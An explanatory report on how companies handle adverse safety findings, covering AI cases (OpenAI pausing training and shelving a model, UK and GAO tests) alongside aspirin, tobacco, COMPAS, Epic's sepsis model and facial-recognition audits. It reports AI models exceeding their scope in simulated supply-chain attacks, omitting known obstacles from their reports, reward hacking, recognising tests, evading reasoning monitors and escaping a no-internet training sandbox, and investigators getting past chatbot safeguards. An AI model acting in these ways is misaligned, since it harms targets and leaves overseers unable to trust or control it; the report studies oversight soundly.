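On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published worrying results for GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation, the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which involve tampering with software that a target relies on. Some press reports attributed these results to GPT-6.1, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* distinguishes between the two models.

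The Next Web, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out these attacks in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were out of scope.

The mix-up matters because GPT-6 Astra was the model OpenAI had already released. In OpenAI's test, it never exceeded its scope, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so about half the time. AISI's test ranked the two models in the opposite order. The tests were different, and AISI ran the model with OpenAI's cyberattack filters switched off, so neither result refutes the other. But a company that cancels one model for overstepping while selling another that oversteps in a different test is relying heavily on its choice of test.

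### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI shelved the release but, according to Digital Trends, planned to investigate what had caused the regression and keep refining the underlying model. On November 17, fifty days after the cancellation, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra probably came out of the same work, since seven weeks is a short time to build a leading model from scratch. If so, OpenAI in effect delayed the model to reformulate it.

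The new model was a better product. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also cut the basic price per token by 20%.

The safety results were more mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those of agents at work. But it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work.

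That omission is close to the second fault for which OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra here, so GPT-6.2 may still have been a large improvement on GPT-6.1. But it was somewhat worse at honest reporting than GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had.

Outside evidence on the first fault, overstepping, is mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose alignment measure scored GPT-6.2 Astra at 37.6% and the previous best model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 9.3%. Much of the gain came from health-care and insurance tasks, where Astra asked permission before acting. This suggests that a more capable model need not be worse at staying within its limits. But 37.6% is still low, and Mowshowitz reports that most user feedback was negative and that "mission creep" was common.

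The AI security company Gray Swan tested a related fault, reward hacking, in which a model exploits a gap in the scoring instead of doing the real task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it in 62.8%. These results are only indirect evidence of whether a model stays within its instructions, since one that rarely cheats on a test may still exceed them elsewhere.

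Good results may also be unreliable. The system card says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that similar scores hide a decline.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* offers some evidence against the simplest form of that worry. It describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, even though one would expect them to behave best when observed. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use. The tests therefore seem useful for comparing models, though they may not reliably predict how often a model will misbehave.

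OpenAI also changed the safeguards around the model. It expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened containment of models during internal training and testing. It planned to offer the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to a small, separately approved group. After finding that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well, it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. These measures may well prevent harm, but most would also be needed if the model's own behaviour had not improved.

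### Pausing training

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra coincided with a pause in training, but a different model had caused the pause. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access during training reached a public chatbot by exploiting a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses. According to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and any use of tools for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place.

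This was OpenAI's second pause of the year. After the Hugging Face break-in, it had stopped some model development for two weeks, Gulf News reports. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

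Customers hardly notice a pause, because the models they already use keep running. The developer's computers sit idle, and it loses time. Losing time can hurt a developer that is racing others, but a pause of a few weeks hurts it much less than taking a popular product off sale.

A pause improves safety only if the developer uses it to change something, as OpenAI did after pausing in September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by mid-November OpenAI had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access. The agent in September was already supposed to be offline, so the change helps only if the new barrier has fewer gaps than the old one.

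OpenAI also treats smaller pauses as routine. *How we measure alignment* says the company tracks warning signs of misaligned behaviour during training and uses them to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. Outsiders would rarely hear of such a pause.

### IBM leaves facial recognition

In June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that the company no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition. He objected to its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

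A 2018 audit found that IBM's facial analysis software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and IBM responded with a more accurate version. By 2020, critics were objecting to any police use of such software. Greater accuracy would not satisfy them, and it might even make the software more useful for surveillance.

According to press reports at the time, facial recognition earned IBM little, so IBM, like 3M, could easily do without the product it withdrew. Amazon and Microsoft, which also sold facial recognition, announced narrower limits within days. Amazon stopped police use of its software for a year and later extended the ban. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police forces until there was a national law governing it.

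The words "general-purpose" also left IBM room to do some facial recognition work. In 2023 it won a contract of about £55 million to build a biometrics system, including face matching, for the British Home Office. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the system was not for mass surveillance. Critics thought it had broken the promise.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Customers resisted OpenAI's attempts to retire GPT-4o. When the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

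OpenAI tried again to withdraw GPT-4o in early 2026. This time it gave two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, that could still be several hundred thousand people. People protested and signed petitions, but OpenAI withdrew the model on February 13.

OpenAI presented GPT-4o's retirement mainly as the end of an old product that few people used, so it is a doubtful example of withdrawal for safety. But OpenAI had partly reversed the model's flattery in April 2025, and many of its admirers valued its warmth and approval. The people most attached to it may have included those it was most likely to harm. Withdrawing it could help them, or it could distress them and lead them to switch to another company's chatbot.

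Developers probably do better to retire such a model before many people depend on it. Giving users notice helps, and so does offering a replacement with some of what they liked. By then, OpenAI had added ways to adjust how warm its newer models sounded.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

All these withdrawals relied on the developer's control of its own servers. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published the weights of its model WizardLM-2, then took them down within about a day because the team had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the files and soon put copies back online.

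A developer can't switch off a downloaded copy of an open model, because the copy runs without any connection to the developer. The European definition of recall includes disabling a system, which in this case would need the help of everyone who has a copy. *Deployment Corrections*, by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, leaves out open models because nobody could enforce most of its restrictions on them.

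A developer can still do several things:

- **Remove the official copy** and ask hosting sites to remove others. This won't stop a determined person, but it makes casual downloads less likely.
- **Close its own service.** In 2025 Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try it, after a US senator complained that it had invented a rape allegation against her. Developers could still use the model elsewhere.
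- **Publish a better version and a warning.** Many businesses will switch if the new version is also more capable. Someone who wants the harmful ability will keep the old one.
- **Use the licence.** A company that runs the model openly may obey a demand to stop, whereas an anonymous user probably won't.

These steps reduce the number of people who use the model by default. That may prevent most of the harm if the model invents allegations or gives rude answers, but it does much less if the model can help make a weapon, because one malicious person with a copy is enough to cause the harm.

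A developer can withdraw an open-weight model completely only before it publishes the weights, and it has more choices at that stage. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, or offer the model through its own servers for some months and publish the weights only if no serious problems appear. It can also decide not to release the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

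## Disputing the finding

A firm that contests an adverse finding can keep selling its product unchanged, at least for a while, as Merck did with Vioxx. Some objections are correct, and a regulator that ignored them all would ban harmless products. But firms have also disputed good evidence, often enough and with similar enough methods that researchers have been able to list them.

### Aspirin and Reye's syndrome

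Reye's syndrome is a rare illness that damages the brain and liver, mostly in children recovering from a virus. The United States had 555 reported cases in 1980, and about a third of the children who developed it died. By then four studies had found that children with flu or chickenpox were more likely to develop it if they took aspirin, so the Centers for Disease Control issued an alert to doctors.

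*Manufacturing Uncertainty* (Michaels and Monforton, 2005) describes how the aspirin industry responded to four studies linking aspirin to Reye's syndrome. The industry listed 17 flaws in the studies and insisted on more reliable ones. With help from the White House budget office, it delayed a major public education programme by two years and compulsory warning labels by four. Even after a federal advisory committee concluded that children with viral infections should avoid aspirin, the industry paid for an announcement that no medicine had been "proven to cause Reye's". The labels became compulsory in 1986, after a consumer group went to court. By 2005 there were only a few cases a year.

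Some of the 17 flaws may have been real, since four studies of this kind cannot prove what causes a disease. But parents didn't need proof to avoid giving aspirin to a feverish child, because other fever medicines were on sale. If aspirin had turned out to be harmless, the warning label would have reduced sales somewhat and done little other damage.

### The methods industries have used

The simplest way to dispute a finding is to demand certainty. From the mid-1950s the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton advised tobacco companies to say that nobody had established cause and effect, that statistics could not provide the answers, and that much more research was needed. A firm can say this about almost any study of human disease, because scientists can't give people a suspected poison to see who falls ill.

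Tobacco companies also paid for their own research. In the 1960s their trade body published a journal for doctors and scientists, and it preferred articles that cast doubt on the link between smoking and disease. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". According to Michaels and Monforton, the campaign delayed regulation and compensation for decades.

A firm can also get the data behind an unwelcome study and reanalyse it, which is sometimes good science. In 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency tightened its limits on fine soot, relying partly on a Harvard study of six cities, and industry critics demanded the data. Harvard gave the data to the Health Effects Institute, which the agency and carmakers jointly fund. The institute's independent reanalysis largely confirmed the result in 2000. Reanalysis misleads when a firm tries many analyses and publishes the one in which the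 harm disappears.

Some firms lobby to change what counts as proof. In the 1990s Philip Morris promoted standards for "good epidemiology" under which regulators would have disregarded any increase in risk smaller than a doubling. Second-hand smoke raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by roughly 20–30%, so regulators would have ignored this increase however many studies found it, even though it causes many deaths when millions of people breathe the smoke.

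Firms and their allies have also attacked the researchers. Herbert Needleman showed in 1979 that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests. Two psychologists who had worked as expert witnesses for the lead industry later accused him of scientific misconduct, and he spent years defending himself before investigators cleared him. In the 1930s and 1940s, when medical journals reported lead poisoning in children, the industry had blamed the victims, claiming that they "were sub-normal to begin with".

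These methods look alike partly because the industries hired the same advisers. Hill and Knowlton worked for chemical manufacturers from 1951, then for tobacco companies, and from 1967 for the asbestos producer Johns-Manville. Hill and Knowlton advised the asbestos industry to admit the hazards that others could demonstrate but to dispute the danger from very small amounts.

*The Science for Profit Model* (2021), by Tess Legg, Jenny Hatchard and Anna Gilmore, reviews research on eight industries and sorts the companies' methods into five broad strategies. Companies influence how scientists conduct and publish research, how people interpret it, and how far it spreads. They also try to change the rules for using science in policy, and to make themselves look like trustworthy sources of it. Companies use all five to increase the volume, credibility, reach and use of favourable science, and to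 reduce those of unfavourable science.

The model describes manufactured doubt well, but it can't show how often firms' objections are wrong, because it draws on research into corporate influence rather than a sample of all disputes. Michaels and Monforton point out that environmental activists can also exploit uncertainty, by demanding certainty that a product will do no harm.

### How honest studies can mislead

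A firm can mislead people by circulating real results selectively, without paying for biased research or saying anything false. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner, 2020) shows this with a model of scientists, policymakers and a propagandist.

Suppose ten independent teams study a harmful product. The studies are small, so each has only a 70% chance of reaching the right answer. On average, seven find harm and three don't. Someone who starts out 50% sure that the product is harmful and reads all ten studies should end up about 97% sure.

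Now suppose the firm sends this person only the three reassuring studies, all of them honest. If they take these for all the evidence, their estimate should fall to about 7%. (Each study that finds harm multiplies the odds of harm by 7/3, and each reassuring one multiplies them by 3/7.)

Small studies make it easier for a firm to dispute a finding. If the ten teams had pooled their subjects in one study, it would have had only about a 5% chance of reaching the wrong answer. With ten small studies, there is a 97% chance that at least one reaches the wrong answer, which the firm can then circulate.

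Sending readers only the reassuring studies misleads them only if they don't know how many studies exist. A reader who received three studies, and knew that there were ten and that the firm had sent every reassuring one, could work out that the other seven had found harm. This is why medical journals ask researchers to register trials before they begin. AI developers have no equivalent duty to list every safety test they run.

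### Three questions to ask about an objection

Since honest firms and dishonest ones both criticise methods and ask for more research, the tone of an objection says little about its quality. Three questions are more useful:

- **Is it specific and testable?** "The science is uncertain" fits any study. "The control group took a drug that prevents heart attacks" can turn out to be false.
- **Does the firm release its data?** Others can then check the objection without relying on the firm.
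- **Would the firm accept a better test?** A firm that wants the truth can say what result would change its mind.

Merck's defence of Vioxx does well on the first question, because a placebo-controlled trial could test its claim that naproxen protected the heart. It does worse on the second. In 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported that the published VIGOR paper had left out three heart attacks among patients on Vioxx. On the third, Merck accepted the placebo results from its colon trial, but it had not completed a trial designed to settle the question about the heart.

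The aspirin makers listed 17 specific flaws, so an objection can satisfy the first question and still serve mainly to delay. A dispute over dyes shows another weakness of that question. In 1973 the US workplace safety agency moved to regulate several chemicals used in making dyes, including benzidine and the similar dichlorobenzidine. Manufacturers accepted that benzidine caused bladder cancer but said that "not a single case" of cancer could be traced to dichlorobenzidine, although studies had already found that it caused cancer in animals.

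The drug company Upjohn blamed bladder cancers at one plant on benzidine, which it had replaced with dichlorobenzidine in the mid-1960s. This claim could be tested only by waiting, because nobody had yet worked with the new chemical long enough for cancers to show. By 1985 cancers were appearing in workers who had arrived after the switch. Michaels and Monforton cite a 1995 study that found eight times the expected rate among these workers. When an objection can be tested only by seeing who falls ill, the firm should at least protect people in the meantime.

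### GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

Senator Maggie Hassan asked the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) to find out how people could misuse commercial AI. In spring 2026, GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, 2026, found that all four chatbots produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack.

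GAO chose the four chatbots using survey and web traffic data, according to MeriTalk (2026). It randomly assigned two to planning a bombing intended to cause mass casualties and two to planning an attack on the electrical grid. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators ran the experiment once with each chatbot.

The safeguards on all four chatbots responded, for instance by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators bypassed them and got what they wanted from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. GAO did not publish its prompts or methods, or reveal which chatbot produced which plan.

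GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance of the sites and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. It called the plans largely viable despite mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one plan chose a date that didn't match any scheduled event, and other answers included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. For safety, GAO did not test every instruction. It assessed whether the information would help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed.

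The companies' later reactions were hard to interpret. One suspended an investigator's account after the testing ended. Two removed parts of the chat histories, but GAO could not tell whether these were safety measures or errors.

### What the companies disputed

All four companies sent written comments, which GAO printed in its report. They disputed what their chatbots' answers meant or whether the answers still mattered, but none seems to have denied that its chatbot gave them.

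Anthropic, which makes Claude, raised the most serious objection. It said GAO had no baseline and so had not measured "uplift", or how much more a person can do with the chatbot than without it. According to IBTimes UK, GAO accepted the value of such a comparison but replied that it had not set out to measure how much faster a chatbot makes the work.

That answer is weaker than it looks, because GAO had not measured how long the work takes with a search engine. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the chatbots turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". This claim about speed may well be right, but Anthropic's objection applies directly to it.

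The objection can also be tested. An evaluator could have one group of people write plans using a search engine and another group write them using both a search engine and a chatbot, then have experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. Anthropic has run such trials for biological weapons, so it presumably accepts the method.

Anthropic also disputed any comparison between the chatbots, since they had not faced the same scenario. MeriTalk reports that GAO conceded to the company that the tests captured a single point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance, and did not support comparisons among platforms.

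With so few trials, GAO can't say how often an attacker would succeed. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 5%. If all four chatbots had the same rate, four successes in four attempts would put it above about 47%, but nobody knows whether they did. GAO can still say that a determined user could get past the safeguards, because one example is enough to show that.

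Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could "reproduce the results" and perhaps improve its safeguards. The usual question about access to data applies here to the evaluator, GAO, which had good reason not to publish its prompts. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. Privately sharing the full record with each developer would let the company check the result without revealing the prompts to anyone else.

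**OpenAI** objected that GAO had not consistently separated what ChatGPT wrote from what came from the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. It also pointed out that ChatGPT had refused many requests or offered safer answers. GAO referred OpenAI to the description of its methods and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. GAO added that its purpose was to examine how people could misuse commercial AI.

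This objection is also specific, and it is partly sound because the investigators did assemble the plans from several sources, including their own experience. If an expert supplied the difficult parts, a novice using the same chatbot might fail. An independent reviewer with access to the transcripts could identify the source of each part of a plan, but the public can't, because GAO has to keep the transcripts secret.

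The point about refusals is much weaker. One company told GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third got harmless answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected to something safer. Kevin Walsh, who oversees technology audits at GAO, thought this was "almost showing off their safeguards" and replied that the investigators had still got the information they were after, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). A user who gets 200 refusals and redirections can keep trying, so a high refusal rate offers little protection unless the company also cuts the user off.

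Google, which makes Gemini, said that GAO had tested earlier models and that Google had kept improving its safeguards. It also cited its policy against dangerous uses, which it expects people to follow, but such a policy is unlikely to deter someone planning a mass murder.

SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that it moderates different accounts differently, and that GAO had used paid American accounts, which carry less risk than free or foreign ones. GAO could test this by repeating the experiment with a free account. The claim is a poor defence even if true, because an attacker in the United States can also buy a subscription. SpaceXAI said it had since improved every layer of its technology, from training to moderation.

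### The older-version objection and OpenAI's replay

All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. An OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News that the results were "concerning" but came from an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). Amazon had likewise complained that a 2019 audit tested an outdated version of its facial-analysis software.

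The point is fair, and GAO agreed that it had tested only the versions available at the time. Yet Walsh also told reporters that the technology "in its current state" can be dangerous, a broader claim than tests of versions then about seven months old can support. But developers replace their models every few months, and a careful study can easily take longer than that to publish. If developers could dismiss a finding just because it was out of date, they could dismiss nearly all outside research.

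A better reply is to rerun the test on the new version, and OpenAI partly did this. It reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three fell short of its policies. It then ran the same requests on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. According to FedScoop, Astra refused the prompts that had produced those three responses. IBTimes UK reports that across the whole set Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, but GAO's report did not independently verify this.

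The replay is useful evidence that OpenAI fixed those particular failures, but much weaker evidence that Astra would have withstood GAO's investigators. The investigators wrote their requests in response to the older model's answers, and would have tried something else if it had refused.

OpenAI also assessed its own model's responses and judged that fewer than 1% broke its policies, while GAO concluded that ChatGPT had provided usable help. Both could be true, because answers that each look harmless may add up to a plan. OpenAI could have missed this if it reviewed the responses one at a time.

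A company confident in its improvements should welcome another covert attempt on its current models. Giving investigators the same 12 hours and letting them adapt would make this the better test.

### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

In some disputes, neither side has made a mistake. COMPAS is a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not charged with a new crime over the next two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants.

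Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that the score was equally accurate for Black and white defendants. Among those rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. So a judge could interpret a high score in much the same way whatever the defendant's race.

Both sets of figures came from the same data. The invented example below has two groups of 1,000 people, and the score means the same thing in each.

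| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 450 of 750 (60%) | 150 of 250 (60%) |
| Low-risk people who reoffend | 50 of 250 (20%) | 150 of 750 (20%) |
| People who don't reoffend but get a high score | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |

The score is fair by Northpointe's measure, because a high score means a 60% chance of reoffending in either group. But it is badly unfair by ProPublica's measure, because people in group A who do not reoffend are about four times as likely to get a high score as those in the other group. The two results differ because a larger share of group A reoffends, so a larger share gets high scores, including more of those who do not reoffend.

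Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, no score can satisfy both measures unless it predicts perfectly. Northpointe could have changed COMPAS to equalise the groups' false alarm rates, but then a high score would have indicated a different likelihood of reoffending in each group.

Northpointe's objection was specific, and anyone could check it because ProPublica had published its data and code. But the company kept the exact calculation behind its own score secret. The argument was about which mistakes matter more, so a better test of the same kind could not settle it. ProPublica's measure seems more relevant to someone who might lose their freedom because of a wrong score, while Northpointe's is more useful to a judge reading the score.

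A different test could still help with another problem, which is that the data recorded new arrests and charges rather than new crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, a score can look equally accurate for both groups while overstating the danger from Black people.

### Epic and its sepsis model

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on about 38,500 hospital stays. At the alert level they chose, within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and only 12% of the patients flagged had sepsis.

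Epic objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up and had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. The company said they had picked a low alert threshold suited to a team that wants to flag more patients.

This objection is specific and testable, and it could explain the false alarms. It can't explain the missed cases, because a higher alert level would have missed even more. It also doesn't address the study's main result, which is independent of the alert level. The researchers measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to a patient without it. Guessing would get this right half the time. Epic had reported 76–83%, but in Michigan the figure was 63%.

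Epic was somewhat more open than Northpointe. It said that hospitals using the model could see the full formula. But researchers elsewhere could not, and Epic had sold the model for years before a large independent test appeared.

In 2022 Epic changed its sepsis model. The health news site STAT reported that the company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it, and made it rely less on whether doctors had ordered antibiotics. The old model's reliance on antibiotic orders was a serious fault. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so the model was partly predicting what the staff knew.

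A second Michigan team later showed how much this could matter when it tested the original model. Over a whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. When the researchers used only predictions made before staff had ordered a blood test for infection, the figure fell to 53%, little better than guessing. Epic and its critics could therefore both have been reporting accurate figures, but an early warning is only useful if it comes before staff already suspect an infection.

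Epic's changes closely matched the faults that outside researchers had found. This doesn't prove that Epic accepted the criticism, since it may already have been working on the changes. But a company can dispute a finding in public while its engineers use it to improve the product.

### Contracts and lawsuits that restrict testing

A firm can also use contracts to stop people from running or publishing a test, which leaves no public result to dispute. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published a comparison in which Oracle's database performed badly. Oracle then added a licence term banning customers from publishing such tests without its permission, and other database companies copied it.

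AI developers' terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which is what someone testing those safeguards has to do. Developers have a good reason for this rule, since a researcher's prompts can look like an attacker's. But a private researcher who repeated GAO's experiment could lose an account or face a lawsuit. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

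American law gives researchers some protection. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that academics who created fake accounts to test websites for discrimination would not commit a computer crime by breaking the sites' terms. A company can still close their accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

In June 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, flagged 100 hateful posts by paying users of the social network X and found that 99 were still up four days later. X Corp., which owns the network, sued CCDH in July. It claimed that the group had broken X's terms of service by using software to collect posts, and had improperly obtained data through a login to a monitoring service. The company sought compensation for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising.

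Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's lawsuit against CCDH in March 2024 under a California law against lawsuits that punish people for speaking out. He concluded that X's real complaint was about what CCDH had published. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals. If X won, other companies could use the same kind of claim against researchers who collect public posts.

X had called CCDH's research misleading, and it could have supported this with specifics. The campaign group had picked one hundred posts, a small sample that may have been unrepresentative, and X had the data to show what it did with all the others. Instead, X sued over how CCDH had collected its data. Breyer noted that X had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that CCDH's statements were false.

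X had also made its data harder to get. Early in 2023 it ended free access for researchers, and press reports put the price of its new large-scale plans at $42,000 a month or more. In November 2023, Reuters reported a survey in which researchers described more than 100 studies of X that they had cancelled, suspended or changed. Many said they feared a lawsuit. At the time, X's case against CCDH was less than four months old, and the judge had not yet ruled.

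## Pressure from regulators, courts and public criticism

Regulators, courts and critics can change a firm's response even if the product is no cheaper to fix. In the payoff model, they can do this in four ways:

- **Raise the chance of a penalty (p).** An investigation does this, and so does publicity that attracts lawyers and witnesses.
- **Raise the size of the loss (L).** Parliament can increase the fine, or customers can leave.
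- **Bring the loss forward.** A government that blocks a product this week costs the firm more than a court that awards the same sum in ten years.
- **Bind rivals equally.** This reduces q, the profit lost by changing the product, because customers can't get the old version elsewhere.

For the invented firm, reformulating at a cost of 40 is the better choice only if the firm otherwise has more than a 22% chance of losing 200. If the chance stays at 10%, the loss would have to exceed 500. Raising a fine works slightly less well than making it more likely, because the firm might still have to pay the fine after reformulating.

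### Acting before the law does

A firm may also change a product because it expects a new law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to campaign for a law, which takes time and money. If they do, both sides try to influence what the law requires.

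Suppose a strict law would be worth 25 to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 10 (the numbers are invented). They would campaign and end up 15 better off. But if the firms voluntarily make changes worth 16, the law would add only 9, less than the cost of the campaign. The consumers then don't campaign and end up 16 better off, and the firms avoid the stricter law. Both sides gain, although the product is less safe than the law would have made it.

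The model predicts that firms have to offer more when campaigning gets easier. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested this with American data on toxic chemical releases, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat. Firms cut their releases faster in states with more members, as the model predicts, though managers and customers in those states may also have cared more about pollution. DuPont also acted early when it supported international limits on CFCs, but it stood to gain from the stricter rule.

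### Naming companies in public: the Gender Shades audit

Public criticism can work even without the threat of a law, and facial analysis software is one of the few products that researchers tested both before and after such criticism. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that sells Face++. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and recorded how often each program misclassified a person's gender. They sent the companies the results in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018.

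Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs. They added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | August 2018 | Error on all faces, May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
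| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |

All three named companies released new versions within about six months of receiving the results. IBM took 66 days, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their updates and suggested that more varied training data had helped. Megvii, which makes Face++, published little about its update, at least in English.

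IBM also repeated the audit itself and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini got 17.0% because they counted every answer, while IBM counted only those in which the software was at least 99% confident. A customer who used every answer would have seen an error rate closer to 17.0%.

Kairos, a small company, responded to the first audit even though the audit had not targeted it. Its founder wrote publicly that the problem mattered to him as a member of a minority.

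Amazon was more combative. It complained that the 2019 audit had tested an old version. It also argued that guessing someone's gender is a different task from matching a face to a police photograph, and that police should use only matches with 99% confidence. The two tasks are different, but Amazon also sold the gender tool, which misclassified nearly a third of the darker-skinned women in the audit.

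The comparison can't establish that naming the three companies made them improve. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse start. The comparison also covers only five companies, all of which update their software regularly. IBM's update came so soon that some of the work may have begun before the audit.

Still, the audit probably at least sped up the updates, given their timing and the companies' own statements. The largest improvements were for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted, but that group also had the most room for improvement. The companies may also have tuned their software to the kind of photograph the audit used. They did not have the photographs, but they could have assembled a similar set by following the method described in the audit.

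The audit also compared competitors. Customers could see that Microsoft had done better than IBM, so each company had a commercial reason to respond even if no regulator took an interest.

### What the law requires of AI developers

In 2018, nobody could fine IBM for doing badly in an audit. Governments have since created some duties for AI developers, but most require them to report a problem or pay for it, and few require them to change the product. The table shows these duties as of early December 2026.

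| Measure | Main duty after something goes wrong | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Report serious incidents, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model if the Commission requires it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission can enforce since August 2, 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensate people harmed by a defect | Compensation, with no set ceiling | Covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026 |
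| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's AI therapy law | None specific to a finding; companies may not offer AI as a therapist | $10,000 per violation | In force since August 2025 |
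| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None | Signed September 29, 2026 |

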